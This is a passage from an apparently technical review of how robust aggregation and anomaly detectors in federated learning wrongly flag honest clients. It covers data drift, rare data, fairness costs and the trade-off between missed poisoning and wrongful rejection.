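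*FLTrust* does not report a false positive rate, but one of its experiments indicates that some honest clients received scores of zero. The experiment tested a variant that keeps negative scores instead of setting them to zero. On handwritten digits with differing client data and no attackers, this change raised the error rate from 5% to 28%. The change affects only negative scores, so some honest updates must have pointed away from the server's. Each client trained on only one small batch per round, so sampling noise may have caused part of the disagreement.

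With a representative root dataset, FLTrust was nearly as accurate as plain averaging when nobody attacked, and far more accurate under most attacks. A skewed root dataset was more of a problem. The experimenters drew a growing share of it from a single class, which gave these error rates without any attack:

| Share of the root dataset from one class | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
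| 10% (representative) | 5% | 11% | 18% |
| 40% | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| 60% | 8% | 15% | 21% |
| 80% | 11% | 16% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

Attacks reduced the amount of skew in the root dataset that training could tolerate. With 20% of clients malicious and 60% of the root dataset from one class, one attack raised the error rate on clothing images to 90%, compared with 12% when the root dataset was representative. An error rate of 90% is no better than chance, so in the worst cases the model learned nothing useful.

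FLTrust can therefore withstand moderate skew, and a company that knows its users may well be able to collect suitable data. But Dou and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that the server's data reflect the clients' data, which the server never sees. If the server's data leave out a group of clients, the server has no basis for trusting updates that mainly serve that group.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, correct updates that disagree with a reference direction instead of rejecting them. In their basic method, DRAG, the reference is a running average of past global updates. The method calculates

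λ = c × (1 − cosine similarity)

where c is a setting between 0 and 1. It then mixes 1 − λ parts of the client's update with λ parts of an equally long update in the reference direction. A second version, for use when some clients may be malicious, takes the reference from a vetted root dataset.

This raises no alerts, but it can still remove what a client has learned. If c is 0.5, a client whose update is at right angles to the reference keeps half of its update. A client whose update points the opposite way has a λ of 1, so the reference direction replaces its update completely. The server would still record that client as a participant, although its data had no influence on the update's direction.

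### Distance in models with many parameters

Distance can be a very precise measure when a model has many parameters. Suppose each parameter of an honest update is independent random noise with the same standard deviation. The update's length depends on the sum of the squared values, and over many parameters the large and small values balance out. With d parameters, the standard deviation of the length is about 1/√(2d) of the average length. For the earlier digit recogniser with 199,210 parameters, that is 0.16%.

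If the average honest length is 1.00, nearly all honest updates have lengths between 0.995 and 1.005. If an attacker adds a malicious shift of length 0.3 to an ordinary honest update, the length of the sum is √(1.00² + 0.3²), or 1.044, because in so many dimensions the noise is almost exactly at right angles to the shift. This is about 28 standard deviations above the honest average, so a distance filter would catch the attacker easily and flag almost no honest clients.

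But this works only if every honest client has noise of the same size. An honest client whose noise is 5% larger sends an update of length 1.05, which is longer than the attacker's, so any cutoff that catches the attacker also flags this client in nearly every round. Noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a client that takes one step on a batch of 58 examples instead of 64 has about 5% more noise. Real updates also vary more than this calculation suggests, because the parameters of a network do not change independently.

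The difficulty comes from reducing the whole update to a single length. Along any one direction, the honest noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.002, so a server that measured the update along the direction of the attack could easily detect a shift of 0.3, while the honest client's extra noise would barely show. But the server usually does not have that direction, and it cannot use length alone to distinguish a concentrated malicious change from slightly more noise in every parameter.

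### Changing update sizes and late models

The normal length of an update changes during training, even when all clients have the same data and settings. In the one-parameter example, if the model starts at 20, the 80 clients with an optimum of 0 move it by 13.0 in the first round and the other 20 move it by 9.8. A fixed limit of 3 would reject all 100 clients. That limit becomes suitable only once the model is close to its final value, and by then a limit loose enough for the first round would be of little use.

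*FTA* (2023), a paper presenting a backdoor attack, reports that the length of honest updates fluctuates when training starts from scratch, making it hard to set one limit for all rounds. The length also depends on the task. At round 10, honest updates had a length of about 1.2 on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST, a clothing dataset. A limit of 1 would have rejected the typical honest update on FEMNIST while accepting the typical one on Fashion-MNIST.

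The experimenters therefore recalculated the limit every round as the average length of the updates, leaving out the longest and shortest. This suits clipping, which they tested, but would be a poor rule for rejection. An average normally lies near the middle, so a server that rejected every update above it would reject roughly half the honest clients.

Late updates cause another problem. In the standard procedure, every client starts from the current global model, but some systems accept results from slow clients after the server has updated that model. Suppose all clients have the same data, with an optimum of 0, and the global model is at 5. One client downloads it, takes ten steps and reaches 1.74, but its connection fails before it can send the result. The other clients complete three rounds, which bring the global model to 0.21.

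The model the slow client returns is 1.53 from the current global model. Clients that started from the current model move only 0.14, so the late client is 11 times as far away, even though its data and training are the same as theirs. The gap is larger when distance is measured from the version the client downloaded, because its update has a length of 3.26, about 24 times the normal length for current clients. To judge the client fairly, the server would have to compare its update with others that started from the same version, which requires a record of past versions and the normal update length for each.

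## Why a real change in a client's data looks like poisoning

A model that arrives late can look suspicious even if the client's data haven't changed. When the data do change, an honest client can send an update that is unlike any of its earlier ones and that an attacker might also have sent.

### Kinds of drift

*Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) defines a concept as the joint distribution of a client's inputs and labels. This distribution can change in two main ways.

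At night, a traffic camera's images get darker, but a car should still be labeled a car. This change in the inputs alone is called virtual drift or covariate shift. When criminals start to exploit a type of payment that used to be harmless, the same kind of payment needs a different label. This change in the relation between inputs and labels is called real drift. *Detection and Adaptation of Staggered Concept Drift in Federated Online Learning*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology (Forsman and Jakobson, 2026), gives examples from trucks that predict their own energy consumption. Assigning a truck to steeper routes causes virtual drift, while an engine software update can cause real drift, because the same sensor readings then correspond to a different consumption.

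Hospitals see changes in both their input data and their patients' outcomes. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) lists changes in patients, treatment protocols and infrastructure as causes. For example, a new scanner changes the images, while a new treatment can change which patients recover.

Drift can also be sudden, gradual or recurring. A broken sensor causes sudden drift. In gradual drift, examples of the new kind slowly replace the old ones. If the change proceeds steadily from round 100 to round 200, a quarter of the examples are new by round 125. In recurring drift, earlier conditions return, as darkness does every night. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Federated Learning under Concept Drift*, Peng, Zhang and Tang (2025) modelled periodic, gradual and random drift and found that the pattern significantly affects how well the shared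 model performs.

A real change in a client's data can change the client's update. While the global model fits the data well, training changes the model only a little. After the data changes, the model makes more errors on it, so the training steps get longer and point in a new direction.

### When honest and malicious updates are the same

Suppose two banks help train a fraud detector. At the first, criminals have begun using a certain kind of small transfer, so analysts label 500 recent transfers of that kind as fraud. At the second, such transfers are still harmless, but an attacker labels 500 of them as fraud so that the shared model will block them. If the two banks' records look alike and they train in the same way, they send the same update, apart from small differences caused by the random order of the examples.

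A test that uses only the updates cannot distinguish a real change in a client's data from poisoning that produces the same updates, so it flags both equally often. The same is true for honest clients whose data have always been unusual. In such cases TPR equals FPR, whatever the test measures and wherever the operator sets the cutoff, so an alert does not help the server tell honest clients from poisoners. If 19 out of 20 banks that send such updates are honest, then on average 19 out of 20 alerts about them are false.

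When a client's data have always been unusual, the server can at least check whether the client's updates have been consistent over time. That check does not help here, because both banks sent ordinary updates until the labels changed.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) described this problem outside federated learning, for models that learn from a continuous stream of data, in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. Drift detectors signal when such a model should adapt. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing detectors cannot distinguish real drift from adversarial drift, in which an attacker injects false data to imitate a change. The detectors measure how much the new data differ from the old, but not whether the new data are genuine.

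Poisoning attacks can be instance-based or concept-based. In an instance-based attack, the attacker inserts individual corrupted examples, which noise filters may catch if there are few of them. In a concept-based attack, the false examples form a coherent pattern, so they do not look like noise or outliers. They can make the model adapt to a change that never happened or stop it from adapting to a real one. But a model that treats every new pattern as an attack cannot adapt to real changes either.

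Korycki and Krawczyk propose a detector that learns the structure of the data and is less sensitive to corrupted examples. They expect real drift to become more common as the stream continues, while attacks come and go and make up a small share of the data. That assumption is less useful for a federated server, because the first honest clients whose data changes are also a small share of all clients.

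### When the updates differ

The argument weakens as the two kinds of update become easier to tell apart. The gap between TPR and FPR can never exceed the total variation distance between their distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose the server knows the direction in which malicious updates differ from honest ones, and updates of both kinds vary normally along it by the same amount. With a cutoff that flags 5% of the honest clients whose data have changed, the best possible test catches these shares of attackers:

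| Difference between the averages, in standard deviations | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 99% |

Many attacks differ greatly from any natural change in a client's data. A change in the weather, for example, does not make a client send random noise or multiply its update by ten. A backdoor attacker also has to teach the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, while keeping its normal accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' FLTracer relies on this by looking for signs that a client is training on a different task from the others.

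But the server rarely knows in advance which direction to examine, and it has to allow for many possible honest changes, while an attacker needs to imitate only one of them. An attacker who does this can do no more harm than an honest client with the same data would, but in the bank example that would still be enough to block harmless transfers.

### Evidence from outside the update

The updates do not contain the information the server needs to tell the two banks apart. An auditor could examine some of the relabelled transfers and check whether customers had reported them as stolen. A truck manufacturer could look up which vehicles had received new engine software in the week their updates changed. Both checks require records that federated learning normally leaves with the client, and checking labels by hand is expensive. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that adversarial drift can waste a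 limited labelling budget, even if an expert recognises every false example.

Trusted data on the server, such as the root dataset that Xiao and colleagues use, can also help, but for real drift it has to include examples from after the change. If the root dataset had last year's fraud labels, the server would favour clients that still use them over the bank that had correctly changed its labels.

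Another option is to wait and see whether other banks report the same kind of fraud, which would make the first bank's update more credible. But an attacker who controls several clients can fake the same sequence, and the model misses the new fraud during the wait.

A drift alarm from the client itself is weaker evidence. The Drift Detection Method, one of the detectors that Forsman and Jakobson consider, monitors the model's error rate. It signals drift when the current error rate plus one standard deviation reaches the lowest earlier rate plus three standard deviations, which amounts to a rise of about two standard deviations. If the lowest rate was 5% over about 1,000 examples, the alarm would come at roughly 6.3%. False labels also raise the measured error rate, so poisoned data could trigger a real alarm, and a malicious client could invent one.

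*Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) proposes looking for anomalies in the weights that clients send, and counts labelling errors and changed data as unintentional poisoning. Under this broader definition, an alert about a drifting client is correct. The definition suits an operator who wants to find any client that no longer fits the shared model, but not one who uses alerts to expel attackers.

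### One client, a group or everyone

How a filter reacts to drift depends on how many clients change at once. Suppose 100 honest clients train a model with one parameter. The model fits their data, so their updates vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. After a change in its data, a client sends an update of about 2 instead. A distance filter rejects updates longer than 1, and an outlier test uses the median-based score with a cutoff of 2.5. Leaving aside the 1% or so that the outlier test flags by chance, the filters flag these clients in the first round:

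| Clients whose data have changed | Flagged by the distance filter | Flagged by the outlier test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | that client | that client |
| 20 | those 20 | those 20 |
| 45 | those 45 | those 45 |
| 50 | those 50 | nobody |
| 55 | those 55 | the 45 whose data have not changed |
| 100 | everyone | nobody |

If all the clients' data changes together, the distance filter flags every client. The server then has no updates to average, so the global model stays where it is and every client is just as far away in the next round. Training stops when the model most needs updating. The outlier test flags no clients in this case, because the median moves with them. It could still flag honest clients if the change affected them unequally. For example, if night fell on 95 outdoor cameras and the other five were indoors, the test would flag those five.

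If one client's data changes before the others', both filters flag that client. A gradual change only delays the alert from the outlier test. The changed client in the table eventually scores about 20, so if its update moves steadily from 0 to 2 over 100 rounds, its score passes the cutoff after about 13 rounds.

Staggered drift is drift that reaches clients at different times. Forsman and Jakobson note that even a change that will eventually affect everyone is likely to appear in a few clients first. Both filters would then reject the clients with the earliest information about the new conditions. As the change spreads, the outlier test keeps rejecting the clients whose data has changed until they make up about half of all clients, and then starts rejecting the others, even though no client has become more or less honest.

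Jothimurugesan and colleagues found local drift of this kind in 16 years of satellite images from five regions of the world. The task was to classify buildings and land use. In Africa, the share of places of worship fell and the share of single-unit homes rose, while the worldwide mix of classes changed slowly. After a major change in 2014, a model trained on all the regions was 48% accurate on Africa and 66% on the rest of the world. If each region were a client, an outlier test could easily have flagged Africa just when the model needed that region's data.

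Clients whose data changes in the same way may look like colluding attackers. Suppose 20 trucks receive the same software update. Their client updates then resemble each other and differ from the rest, as they would if one attacker controlled all 20. FLAME would reject them, because it keeps only a cluster that contains more than half the clients. The defences ProDiGy and STAR-FL treat close similarity as suspicious in itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest identifying colluding attackers from FLTracer's record of how each flagged client differed, but the 20 trucks could well produce matching records too. Multi-Krum might accept the trucks' updates, since each has several close neighbours, but it would accept those of 20 colluding attackers for the same reason.

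### FLTracer's driving test

Zhang and colleagues tested FLTracer while clients' data changed. They divided BDD100K, a collection of driving images, among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The model learned to recognise ten kinds of road object. The clients started with daytime images, then added dusk images in round 200 and night images in round 300. The attackers began planting a backdoor in round 200 and continued after the night images were added.

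FLTracer stopped the backdoor, which had succeeded without a defence, and the model's performance on its main task stayed close to its level without an attack. Zhang and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve, which suits data where the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest.

This shows that FLTracer can stop a backdoor while conditions change for everyone. But all the clients added dusk and night images in the same rounds and kept their daytime images, which made the change smaller. The test did not include an honest client whose data changed before the others' did, which is the harder case for a filter that compares clients.

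The paper also reports false positive rates for five backdoor attacks on the driving images. The description of the dataset suggests that these runs used the same changing data:

| Filter | Average FPR | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 23.7% | 23.3% to 24.1% |
| FLAME | 29.6% | 26.3% to 30.7% |
| DnC | 5.2% | 0% to 25.9% |
| FLTracer | 0.9% | 0.1% to 3.8% |

DnC, which compares only updates from the same round, flagged no honest clients in four of the five tests, as one would expect when all clients change together. Multi-Krum's false alerts come almost entirely from its quota, so little can be learned from them about drift. The false-alert rates are also not broken down by phase. Most are multiples of one in 900, which fits 100 rounds with nine honest clients each, so they may cover only the dusk phase.

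To compare a client with its own past, FLTracer uses a Kalman filter to predict what the client will send. Zhang and colleagues assume that honest clients' data stay the same or change gradually, and that an attacker's behaviour changes abruptly. If an honest client's data do change abruptly, they write, "we sacrifice those clients" to keep poisoned data out. A truck that receives new software overnight would be one such client. FLTracer's verdicts last only one round, so the truck could return later, but Zhang and colleagues do not measure how soon FLTracer would accept it again.

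Zhang and colleagues criticise two earlier methods, FLDetector and FedRecover, for assuming that honest clients' data never change. These methods treat a client whose data have changed as an attacker, and FedRecover replaces its update with an estimate based on its behaviour before the change. FLTracer allows for changes in honest clients' data, but only slow ones.

### A defence that tests for attacks and drift

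*Adaptive Federated Learning Defense Against Byzantine Attacks and Concept Drift in IIoT*, by Alhelou, Singh and Wang, describes a defence for industrial networks that was meant to handle both attacks and drift. Each client monitors network traffic for intrusions and trains an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal traffic and reproduces unusual traffic badly. The first version of the defence had separate tests for attacks and drift.

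To detect attacks, the server calculates the L2 norm (length) of each client's update and flags any client whose norm is more than one standard deviation above the mean. If it flags no clients, it averages all the updates; otherwise, it switches to Krum and uses the number of flagged clients as the assumed number of attackers.

The drift test compares a client's current data with reference data, one feature at a time. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the Population Stability Index (PSI):

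PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the current and reference shares of the data in range i. Suppose half the reference values of a feature are low and half are high, and the current split is 80% to 20%. The PSI is then 0.42, well above the limit of 0.2. The defence keeps the client but gives it a weight of 1/(1 + PSI), using the largest PSI of any feature. In this example the weight is 0.71. The client also trains for two extra passes on its recent data.

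In simulations with five clients, two of which had drifting data, these measures recovered most of the performance lost to drift. The F1 score for detecting intrusions was 0.837 without drift. Gradual drift lowered it to 0.712, and the measures raised it to 0.825. Sudden drift lowered it to 0.689, and the measures raised it to 0.819.

The drift test needs the client's data, which a federated server does not have, so the client would have to run the test and report the result honestly. The test also examines only the features, so it cannot show whether a change is genuine. An attacker who feeds a client altered traffic would cause drift too.

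To save computing power, Alhelou and colleagues then dropped the separate drift test from the version they ran on five Raspberry Pi computers. They argue that the length test catches abnormal updates whether an attack or drift caused them, and that Krum filters out outliers "of any origin". This version therefore treats an honest client whose data has changed the same way as an attacker.

Two of the five clients were malicious. One multiplied its update by ten. The other flipped the signs of its update, and its data also drifted suddenly. An honest client's data drifted gradually. The server averaged all the updates in the first round, then flagged two clients in the second round and one in each of the third and fourth. The F1 score averaged 0.828 over the four rounds.

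The paper does not identify the flagged clients or report a false positive rate. Flipping an update's signs does not change its length, so one of the two alerts in the second round may well have come from drift. The cutoff is also very low for such a small group. If the lengths of five honest updates are normally distributed, the test flags each client about 20% of the time and at least one client in about 90% of rounds, even with no drift or attack. After any alert, Krum keeps only one update, so at least two of the three honest clients contributed nothing in each of the last three rounds.

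Frequent alerts also undermine the aim of saving time. Averaging took about 1 second, Krum 8 seconds and the length test 2 to 3 seconds. One round of averaging and three rounds of the length test followed by Krum would take about 8 seconds per round on average, the same as using Krum every time. Alhelou and colleagues report 4 to 5 seconds, but they count Krum as running in 40% of rounds, while in their results it ran in three out of four.

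No published study appears to measure how often these filters flag honest clients under controlled drift. A suitable experiment would include no attackers and would change the data of one client, then a fifth of the clients, then all of them, with each change made in a known round. It would report the false positive rate before and after each change, separately for clients whose data changed and those whose data did not.

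### Separate models for separate concepts

Research on drift has developed alternatives to rejecting changed clients. According to Jothimurugesan and colleagues, earlier federated methods either assumed that all clients drift at the same time or suppressed updates from a drifting minority, so that the model never learned the minority's concept. Their own algorithm, FedDrift, gives each concept its own global model. At each time step it works as follows:

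1. Each client tests all the current global models on its new data and finds the one with the lowest error.
2. If that lowest error has risen by more than a set amount since the last step, the client starts a new model. Otherwise it joins the group that trains the best-fitting model.
3. The server checks how much worse each model performs on another group's data than on its own group's. If the increase is small in both directions, it merges the two groups.
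4. Each group trains its own model by federated averaging.

In a test with ten clients and four concepts based on handwritten digits, FedDrift averaged 93.8% accuracy. A single model trained by federated averaging reached 83.0%, and an idealised method given every client's true concept reached 94.3%. On the satellite images, FedDrift reached 64.8% and the single model 58.6%. FedDrift switched Africa to the model for Oceania in 2014 and gave Africa its own model from 2016.

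FedDrift trains a client with a new concept separately, so the client's data remain useful without disturbing the others. This avoids having to decide whether a changed client is honest. Forsman and Jakobson adapt the idea to trucks with limited computing power, and reassign clients to groups only when one of them detects drift instead of at every step. They note that when a few clients change, a server that accepts the change prepares the other clients if they are about to experience it too, but damages their model if they are not.

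Jothimurugesan and colleagues call such damage "model poisoning", although no client in their experiments is malicious. Separate models would also confine the damage from some real attacks. A client with false labels would get its own model, which few honest clients would choose because it would fit their data badly. A backdoored model is more dangerous because it can work normally on clean data. Honest clients might choose it in the first step, or the server might merge it with their model in the third step.

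## Who is wrongly rejected, and what it costs

The harm done by a 5% false positive rate depends on which clients the filter rejects. Suppose it rejects five of 100 honest clients every round. The server loses little if the five are different each time, because the other 95 hold similar data. But if the filter always rejects the same five, and only they have photographs of kangaroos, the model never learns to recognise a kangaroo.

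Real false alerts are often closer to the second case. In the FedMAST experiments, five of the 100 clients received a third of the false alerts. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports a similar finding by Touat and colleagues that robust methods may filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, which particularly affects minority groups.

### Rare data and unusual hospitals

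Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, tested whether servers accept updates from honest clients with rare images. They gave ten honest clients and one attacker pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, which CIFAR-10 does not contain, and counted how often the server accepted each client's update. Krum never accepted an update from any of the ten honest clients. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of them took part in the same round, presumably because their updates were then near neighbours of each other. The Multi-Krum result is stronger evidence, because Krum accepts only one client per round and so rejects most ordinary clients too.

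In a second test, 90 clients had similar data, but one honest client also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of WOW Airlines planes. Krum rejected this client for being too different, and the global model did badly on those planes. Without a defence, accuracy was more equal across clients, but the attacker also succeeded.

A client's size is a poor guide to whether it will lose influence. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight aggregation rules on medical data divided among the hospitals or regions that collected them. The median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping all gave less influence to whichever institution sent the most unusual updates. In heart disease data from four hospitals, this was the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients. In breast cancer and skin lesion data, each from six institutions, the institutions that lost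 influence were larger ones. The correlation between size and influence in those two datasets ranged from −0.35 to −0.77, although a correlation based on six institutions is imprecise.

Weighting each hospital by its number of patients can create the opposite problem. A weighted median is the value with half the total weight on either side, so a client with more than half the weight always determines it. One of the six centres in the skin lesion dataset holds 53.4% of the images, so under a weighted median it would set every parameter of the global model. The other five would contribute nothing, even though the server had rejected none of them.

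Other systems deliberately give more influence to clients that the model serves badly. In q-fair federated learning, each client multiplies its update by its own error raised to the power q. If q is 1, a client with twice the error sends an update twice as long, other things being equal. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, point out that a filter based only on length cannot distinguish such a client from an attacker who enlarges an update. Their defence rejected at most 9.7% of the updates from the honest clients with the highest error, but it needs 20 trusted examples of every class.

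### Accuracy lost when nobody attacks

False alerts do not always lower overall accuracy. Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained models without attackers, with ten of 100 honest clients taking part in each round. The models classified handwritten digits (MNIST), handwritten characters (EMNIST) and news articles (AGNews), with these accuracies:

| Rule | MNIST | EMNIST | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 94.9% | 63.8% | 81.5% |
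| Trimmed mean | 94.9% | 80.3% | 81.6% |
| Krum | 94.0% | 78.5% | 72.7% |

With Krum, performance fell by almost nine percentage points on the news articles but only one on the digits. On the characters, both robust rules did far better than no screening. The q-fair method enlarges updates, which can make the training steps too long, so discarding extreme values probably helped. These losses and gains may therefore not carry over to ordinary federated averaging.

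The comparison of detectors by Dou and colleagues also includes the accuracy of the final model when every client is honest. For CIFAR-10, it can be set beside the share of honest clients that each detector flagged:

| Detector | Honest clients flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 43% | 72% |
| FLDetector | 35% | 77% |
| FreqFed | 19% | 79% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 81% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 75% |
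| SafeFL, clustering variant | 0% | 84% |

Apart from DeepSight, the detectors that flagged more clients produced less accurate models. But DeepSight and SafeFL both flagged no clients, and their models still differed in accuracy by nine points, so something other than rejection must affect accuracy. FLAME, for example, also shortens updates and adds noise. Given the errors in this paper's other figures, the table is only weak evidence of how much each false alert reduces accuracy.

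An average over all clients can also hide who is harmed. *FedTilt* (Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang, 2025) distinguishes fairness between clients from fairness between the classes of data within one client. A model could be equally accurate for every hospital and still miss a rare disease in all of them.

Sun, Liu and colleagues report accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients. On the news articles, under the most damaging of seven attacks, Krum's model was 64% accurate overall and 48% accurate for that tenth. FUSE's model was 78% accurate overall and 64% accurate for that tenth. FUSE served the worst-off clients much better than Krum did, but mostly because its model was better for everyone.

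### Rare network attacks under the median

Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied differences between classes in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*. They trained a network attack detector on UNSW-NB15, a dataset of 175,341 traffic records in which some of the nine attack types are common and others, such as worms, are very rare. Ten clients trained the model, and the server took the median of their updates for each parameter. In some runs the clients also added noise during training for differential privacy, which formally limits how much a model can reveal about any one record.

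To compare attack types, the researchers divided the detection rate of the worst-detected type by that of the best-detected one. A ratio of 1 means that the model detects all types equally well. An ordinary neural network had these ratios:

| Privacy noise | All clients honest | 40% of clients flip labels | 40% of clients send random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Moderate | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
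| Strong | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

With strong privacy noise, the model detected only 52.5% of shellcode attacks and 20% of worms. Tory and colleagues suggest that noise makes rare-class updates look more like malicious ones, so the median suppresses them. But the server used the median in every run, so we can't tell from these results how much of the loss the median caused. Without privacy noise, the worst-detected type was still detected at three-quarters the rate of the best-detected type. Tory and colleagues call the privacy setting the main cause of the loss.

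The result for worms is based on only five examples, so detecting one more would have raised the detection rate by 20 percentage points. The study also used only one dataset, and all ten clients had the same mix of traffic, so no honest client stood out. Tory and colleagues expect rare attacks to be detected less often when only a few clients have seen them, but they did not test this.

### Skipping a round, down-weighting and expulsion

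The harm from a false alert also depends on how the server responds. Dou and colleagues ignore a flagged client's model for that round only, because attackers may behave normally in other rounds and permanent removal could exclude honest clients.

Malkani's experiments give an idea of what expelling an honest hospital would cost. To separate the damage done by a malicious hospital from the loss of its honest data, he also trained models with that hospital simply absent. For the largest hospital in each dataset, under robust rules that give every client equal weight, the results were as follows:

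| Dataset | Largest hospital's share of the data | Loss from its absence | Further loss if it attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 53.4% | 7.5 to 10.4 points | 2.3 to 3.8 points |
| Heart disease | 40.9% | 15.0 to 19.1 points | at most 2.6 points |

With these rules in place, wrongly expelling the largest hospital would therefore do more damage than an attack by it would add. This holds only for the untargeted attacks Malkani tested, and losing a smaller hospital would usually do less damage. Under rules that weight clients by their data, however, an attack by the largest skin lesion centre did 16 to 25 points more damage than the loss of its data alone.

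Wrongly expelling honest clients also weakens the defence. If two of ten hospitals are malicious and the server expels three honest ones, the malicious share rises from 20% to 29%. Some rules also need a minimum number of clients. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a round can be unsafe because too few clients take part, even if the share of attackers is small. Krum, for example, needs at least 2*a* + 3 clients to withstand *a* attackers. With five hospitals it can withstand one attacker, but wrongly expelling one honest hospital leaves only four, which is too few.

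An expelled client may also lose payment or access to the shared model. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that incentive schemes can punish honest clients that do not conform, and that clients with rare data are often undervalued or excluded.

Down-weighting is a compromise between accepting an update and skipping it. A flagged client with a weight of 0.3 still has some influence on the model each round. This lets the model learn something from clients with rare data, but it also leaves an attacker with the same weight some influence.

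### Reviewing alerts by hand

An operator could have someone investigate each alert before acting on it. With FLTracer's average error rates and 0.1% of clients malicious, 100,000 updates produce 2,764 alerts, of which 97 are correct. If each review took 15 minutes, reviewing them all would take 691 hours, or about seven hours per attacker found. With 10% of clients malicious, finding each attacker would take about 19 minutes.

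These figures assume that a reviewer can reach the right answer in 15 minutes, which is optimistic when the reviewer cannot see the client's data. A hospital can explain that it has bought a new scanner, but asking phone owners about their updates is impractical.

When nearly all alerts are false, a reliable review saves money only if it costs less than the wrongful rejection it prevents. A review probably costs more than losing one phone update, but very likely less than wrongly expelling a hospital. A server could therefore skip flagged updates automatically and require a review only before expelling a client. It could also keep a record of clients already cleared, since a few unusual clients trigger many of the false alerts, but an attacker could then pass a review before starting to attack.

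### Weighing missed attacks against wrongful rejections

Let M be the expected cost of accepting one malicious update and R the expected cost of rejecting one honest update. Skipping flagged updates is worthwhile if the attacks it stops would cost more than the honest updates it loses:

M × correct alerts > R × false alerts

M must therefore be at least R times the number of false alerts per correct alert. With 0.1% of clients malicious, that number is about 27 for FLTracer and about 610 for FLAME, using its average rates against backdoors.

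The following example is illustrative, with invented costs. A server receives 100,000 updates, 100 of them malicious, and FLTracer catches 97 attackers and flags 2,667 honest clients. Losing an honest update costs 1 unit. The total cost depends on how much harm each accepted malicious update does:

| Response | M = 10 | M = 300 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 1,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
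| Skip flagged updates | 2,697 | 3,567 | 5,667 |

If an accepted attack does only 10 units of harm, the filter does more harm than the attackers. If it does 300 units, the filter cuts the total harm by almost 90%.

Expelling the flagged clients is harder to justify, because skipping their updates already stops most of the attacks. If all 2,764 flagged clients took part in another round, FLTracer would miss about three of the 97 attackers among them. Expulsion would prevent those three attacks, saving about 900 units at M = 300, but would lose about 2,600 honest updates that FLTracer would have accepted. It would be worthwhile only if M were above about 860. This assumes that attackers attack in every round and that flags are independent between rounds.

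If harm and benefit are both proportional to an update's weight, down-weighting all flagged clients by the same amount is never better than both accepting them all and skipping them all. Down-weighting makes more sense when a backdoor needs a certain strength to work, or when the operator does not know M and wants to avoid the worst outcome of either choice.

A high FPR can be acceptable when a single accepted backdoor could do great harm, for example by making a diagnostic model miss tumours in certain images. Accepting every update does not necessarily protect minorities either. Wang and colleagues warn that backdoors aimed at rare inputs can mainly harm small groups of users.

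A defence that noticeably lowers accuracy when there is no attack can still be worth using. In the news article test, random noise from attackers cut the unscreened model's accuracy from 81.5% to 27.1%, while Krum's stayed at 72.7%. Krum would therefore give higher average accuracy if the chance of such an attack were above about 16%. The trimmed mean did better still, with 81.6% without the attack and 79.7% with it, but its accuracy fell below 40% under several other attacks.

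False alerts also do little harm when clients are interchangeable. A keyboard app with millions of similar users can discard a third of each round's updates and select more phones to replace them, as long as the filter does not keep discarding updates from speakers of the same dialect. R should therefore vary between clients. An operator can estimate it for a group of clients as Malkani did for hospitals, by training once without them and measuring how much worse the model performs, including on that group's own data.

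## Detectors that compare each client with its own past

An honest client with unusual data often sends nearly the same unusual update every round. If the server stores earlier updates, it can compare each client's new update with that client's previous ones, which makes the honest client look normal.

Subtracting a client's previous update from its new one removes the client's lasting offset. In the earlier example of ten clients whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the client with an offset of 1 had a median-based score of about 10. The difference between two successive updates has a standard deviation of about 0.14 for all ten clients, so that client no longer stands out. The standard deviation is higher than 0.1 because both updates contain noise. Comparing the new update with the average of ten earlier ones would lower it to about 0.105.

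However, updates also change because the global model moves between rounds. Some detectors therefore predict what each client should send next.

### Predicting the next update

In the one-parameter example of training, ten steps take a client about 65% of the way from the global model to its own optimum. If the global model is at 0, a client with an optimum of 5 sends an update of 3.26. If the global model then moves to 1, the client's next update shrinks by 0.65, to 2.61. The server can predict this second update from the first one, the movement of the global model and the 65% figure. It doesn't need to know the client's optimum, so unusual data don't make the prediction worse.

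FLDetector (2022) applies this idea to whole models. Instead of the single percentage, it uses an approximate Hessian, a matrix that describes how the slope of the error changes with the parameters. The server measures the distance between each client's predicted and actual updates, normalises it, and averages it over recent rounds to get a suspicion score.

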